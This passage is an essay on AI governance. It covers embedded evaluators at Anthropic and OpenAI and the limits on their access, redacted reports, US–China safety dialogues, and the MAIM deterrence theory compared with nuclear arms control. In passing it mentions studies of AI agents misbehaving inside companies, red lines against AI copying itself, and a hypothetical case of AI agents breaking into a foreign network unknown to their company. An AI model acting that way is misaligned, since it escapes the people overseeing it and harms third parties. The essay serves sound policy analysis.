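The terms come mainly from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

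Critics argue that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. None of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages, and Apollo cannot have a substantive conversation with an employee outside an approved list without OpenAI's involvement, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training," according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

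OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also agreed to let Transluce give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the program, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but also make clear that it falls short of what Altman promised.

Anthropic gave METR better access but removed a great deal from METR's report. In August, before the company announced the new arrangement, METR had begun studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team's time adds up to a little over six months of one person's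 work, about twice the work JASON put into its study of nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A committee of the British Parliament then asked about the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused to give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

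Anthropic said it left out the details because they could help other developers move faster. This is a serious argument, and someone worried about an AI race might agree with it. But PSAC's scientists could discuss secret evidence with a president entitled to see it, whereas METR's evaluators have seen evidence that a parliamentary committee cannot get.

How much a company redacts from an assessment may depend on the subject. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk that AI agents would misbehave inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found no redactions that mattered to its conclusions beyond those it noted. Information about the speed of a company's research is probably more valuable to its competitors, so companies may redact more of it.

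METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public, whereas most of JASON's unwelcome findings were not public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Payment is another problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its study, only free use of Anthropic's models, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But Anthropic is paying the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. It plans to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

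Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, which is roughly RAND's entire 1962 income in today's money. The field may therefore lack funding from outside the companies being evaluated more than it lacks funding overall.

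### Routes into office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service and TechCongress pay for people with technical knowledge to work temporarily in Washington. Horizon places fellows in government and at think tanks, and TechCongress places fellows in Congress. A fellow can learn how officials make decisions, and officials can find out whether the fellow is useful.

These fellowships mostly start people in junior posts, whereas John McNaughton had already had a distinguished career when he entered the Pentagon. Morton Halperin, who was much younger, is a more encouraging example for a fellow, but he worked for people who wanted an agreement. A fellow whose boss has no interest in AI safety will have trouble doing anything similar.

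In September, Britain promoted the AI governance specialist Jade Leung to vice-chair of the AI Security Institute and made her security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She had earlier worked on AI governance at Oxford and at OpenAI. Her career resembles those of the arms controllers who moved between universities, research institutes and government, except that she also worked for a company the government may want to regulate.

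The American government also created an AI task force in 2026. It is too early to know whether it will bring in AI specialists or mainly coordinate officials who already work for other agencies.

### Talks with Chinese experts

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Western and Chinese scientists together since 2023. At a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

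AI governance expertise in 2026 resembles Pugwash before 1964, when scientists could agree that something was dangerous but had not yet worked out what each government should do. METR now thinks AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Negotiators would have to decide how much human involvement counts as "assistance" if an AI does most of the research and a person approves the result.

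The participants also face a different information problem. At Pugwash, the Americans often knew more about Soviet missiles than the Soviet civilians did. In talks on AI, university scientists from both countries may know little about the most advanced models because companies keep the details secret. An evaluator who has seen the details may be unable to share them. Research on nuclear safety suggests that this secrecy will make cooperation harder. Ding (2024) studied American efforts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China, and found that sharing complex methods required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information.

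Officials have made some progress. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The organisers of the Asilomar conference later included the same idea in a list of seven principles.

Some people want to go further and set up a hotline between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. It could help if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese computer network and Beijing suspected the American government. Washington could explain what had happened, much as the CIA's analysts in 1961 expected a president to explain a stray missile.

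An air force would probably know that it had lost a bomber, but an AI company may not know what its agents have done, or may not want to tell the government. An AI hotline would therefore depend on companies to detect incidents and report them within hours. It would also need technical staff at both ends, because a president could not judge whether an agent was still running.

### Whether AI governance has a theory like strategic stability

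Strategic stability gave the arms controllers a way to judge a new weapon, by asking whether it made striking first more tempting. Officials could disagree about the answer and still understand what the disagreement was about.

AI experts have no comparable test. Shaw and colleagues describe a "gaping disconnect" between people who fear human extinction or loss of control and people who ask whether a terrorist could use AI to make a weapon. Both groups might support an AI Security Institute but would probably want it to test for different things. They may share values and some policies, but too few beliefs about cause and effect to meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community.

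One candidate for a shared theory is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 and named after mutual assured destruction. They argued that if a country tried to gain dominance by building superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, for instance by hacking or destroying its data centers. Knowing this, each country would hesitate to try.

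The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A country whose missiles would survive a first strike can wait to be attacked before it responds, but a country that waits for its rival to finish a superintelligent AI may be unable to respond afterward. MAIM therefore requires governments to act first and on suspicion, which Schelling wanted to make less attractive.

Suppose, for illustration, that a government rates the harm from losing the AI race at 100, and the harm from sabotage and the rival's response at 10. If sabotage always works, the government should use it once it thinks there is more than a 10 percent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If sabotage works half the time, the threshold rises to 20 percent. By comparison, a country with well-protected missiles in Schelling's game could wait until the chance of an attack reached about 83 percent.

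Governments would also struggle to estimate that chance. Even after working inside Anthropic, METR thought the company might be improving its models between 1.3 and three times as fast as before. A foreign intelligence agency would usually know less and could easily mistake ordinary commercial progress for a bid for dominance. Sabotage might also fail, since a company can keep copies of a model in several places.

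Supporters of MAIM can reply that frightened governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory about it. Hendrycks and his coauthors proposed making sabotage less dangerous by agreeing on a clear ladder of responses and building data centers away from cities. A cyberattack on a data center would also do far less harm than a nuclear war. These points justify studying MAIM, but they give little reason to expect it to keep the peace.

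Baum and colleagues (2022) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from nuclear deterrence. They suggested that countries could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure, whereas MAIM depends on data centers being open to attack. In a model of a technology race by Stafford and colleagues (2022), closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. Two equal nuclear forces can be stable if both are well protected, so an arms controller's intuition that equality is stabilizing could be wrong for AI.

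### What writers on nuclear lessons conclude

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of the atomic bomb, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that nuclear history can be useful even where AI is very different from nuclear technology, because it gives people words for describing strategic problems, shows which policies are unlikely to work, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

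This is a sensible defence of the comparison, but Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI. Writers who thought the comparison useless were therefore less likely to be in the sample. Most of the works also concern technologies, treaties or institutions rather than the people who developed the ideas, and Hatz cites only three for the role of expert communities.

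One of the three is Maas's 2019 article on military AI. Maas was hopeful about such communities there, but also argued that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many uses besides weapons. Together, these points suggest that a community like the arms controllers could be more useful on a narrow military problem than on AI as a whole.

Fujimoto and Benz think existing arms control experts are unprepared for AI and want AI researchers to take the lead. They concede it may be too early for treaties and point in the meantime to confidence-building measures, by which countries reduce suspicion through openness and cooperation without agreeing to limits. Their case for AI researchers is strongest on technical questions, since someone has to define what a treaty would measure, and weaker on diplomacy, where Carl Kaysen and McNaughton were useful without being weapons designers.

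Shaw and colleagues want to start before AI systems are in military use, because limits are harder to agree on afterwards. They think AI developers, governments and security experts each understand only part of the problem and have no permanent forum for working together. They hope regular Asilomar conferences will provide one, as Pugwash did for nuclear scientists, and are planning the second for April 2027. They also want more participants from outside the powerful Western countries. If the conferences are to resemble Pugwash, the most important additions would be Chinese experts who can argue with their own government.

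### Whether the differences weaken the case for building expertise

Because private companies control AI, the case for training experts is weaker unless someone also gets them access to company information. A government with 50 excellent specialists will learn little if companies can withhold the evidence. It needs auditors who can find problems in a company's records and lawyers who can write rules that force disclosure. Nuclear power may be a better precedent here than nuclear weapons. Some of the works Hatz reviewed recommend a rule from reactor safety that requires developers to show that certain risks are below a set level before proceeding. People who can judge such evidence would be useful even without an AI treaty.

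AI's many uses mainly change the kind of expertise a government needs. A long-range nuclear missile was clearly a weapon, but a hospital, a bank and an army may all use the same AI model. Hickey (2024) drew on a later missile treaty to argue that negotiators need ways to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. A small group of generalists could not make that distinction in every industry, so the field probably needs more people than arms control did, including specialists in biology, computer security and military command.

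A more serious weakness in the precedent is that AI experts disagree about what the technology will be able to do and whether people could lose control of it. Officials can therefore find a respected expert to support almost any policy. After Hiroshima, people argued about what to do with the bomb, but they knew what it could do to a city. Nuclear experts also had serious disagreements, but a calculation could sometimes settle a technical point, as when Hans Bethe accepted the cavity theory. AI governance would benefit from more people who can design tests that both sides of a dispute would accept in advance.

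Building AI safety expertise will take work on methods as well as training. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Evaluators who test only a model may also miss the effect of the software around it. Better software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Faster progress makes some kinds of expertise much less valuable. If open models take four to seven months to catch up with the leading closed ones, they could catch up 14 to 24 times in eight years, the time between the Udaipur paper and the ABM Treaty. A treaty that limited a particular type of model would probably be out of date before anyone signed it. Hatz similarly suggests that the most relevant nuclear comparison may change faster than scholars can study it. This speed is a reason to train people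 who can revise rules quickly, and to spend less on specialists in any one generation of models.

Methods for verifying AI safety are still undeveloped, which strengthens the case for building expertise early. Fujimoto and Benz recount that inspectors could distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show that an AI model is safe. Researchers are learning to interpret how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept.

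Computer chips may be easier to monitor than models because they are physical objects and few companies can make the most advanced ones. They are still harder to detect than uranium, and chip controls cannot stop someone from running a leaked model. Engineers could work on these problems now, before governments agree on what to limit, as engineers built spy satellites years before SALT relied on them.
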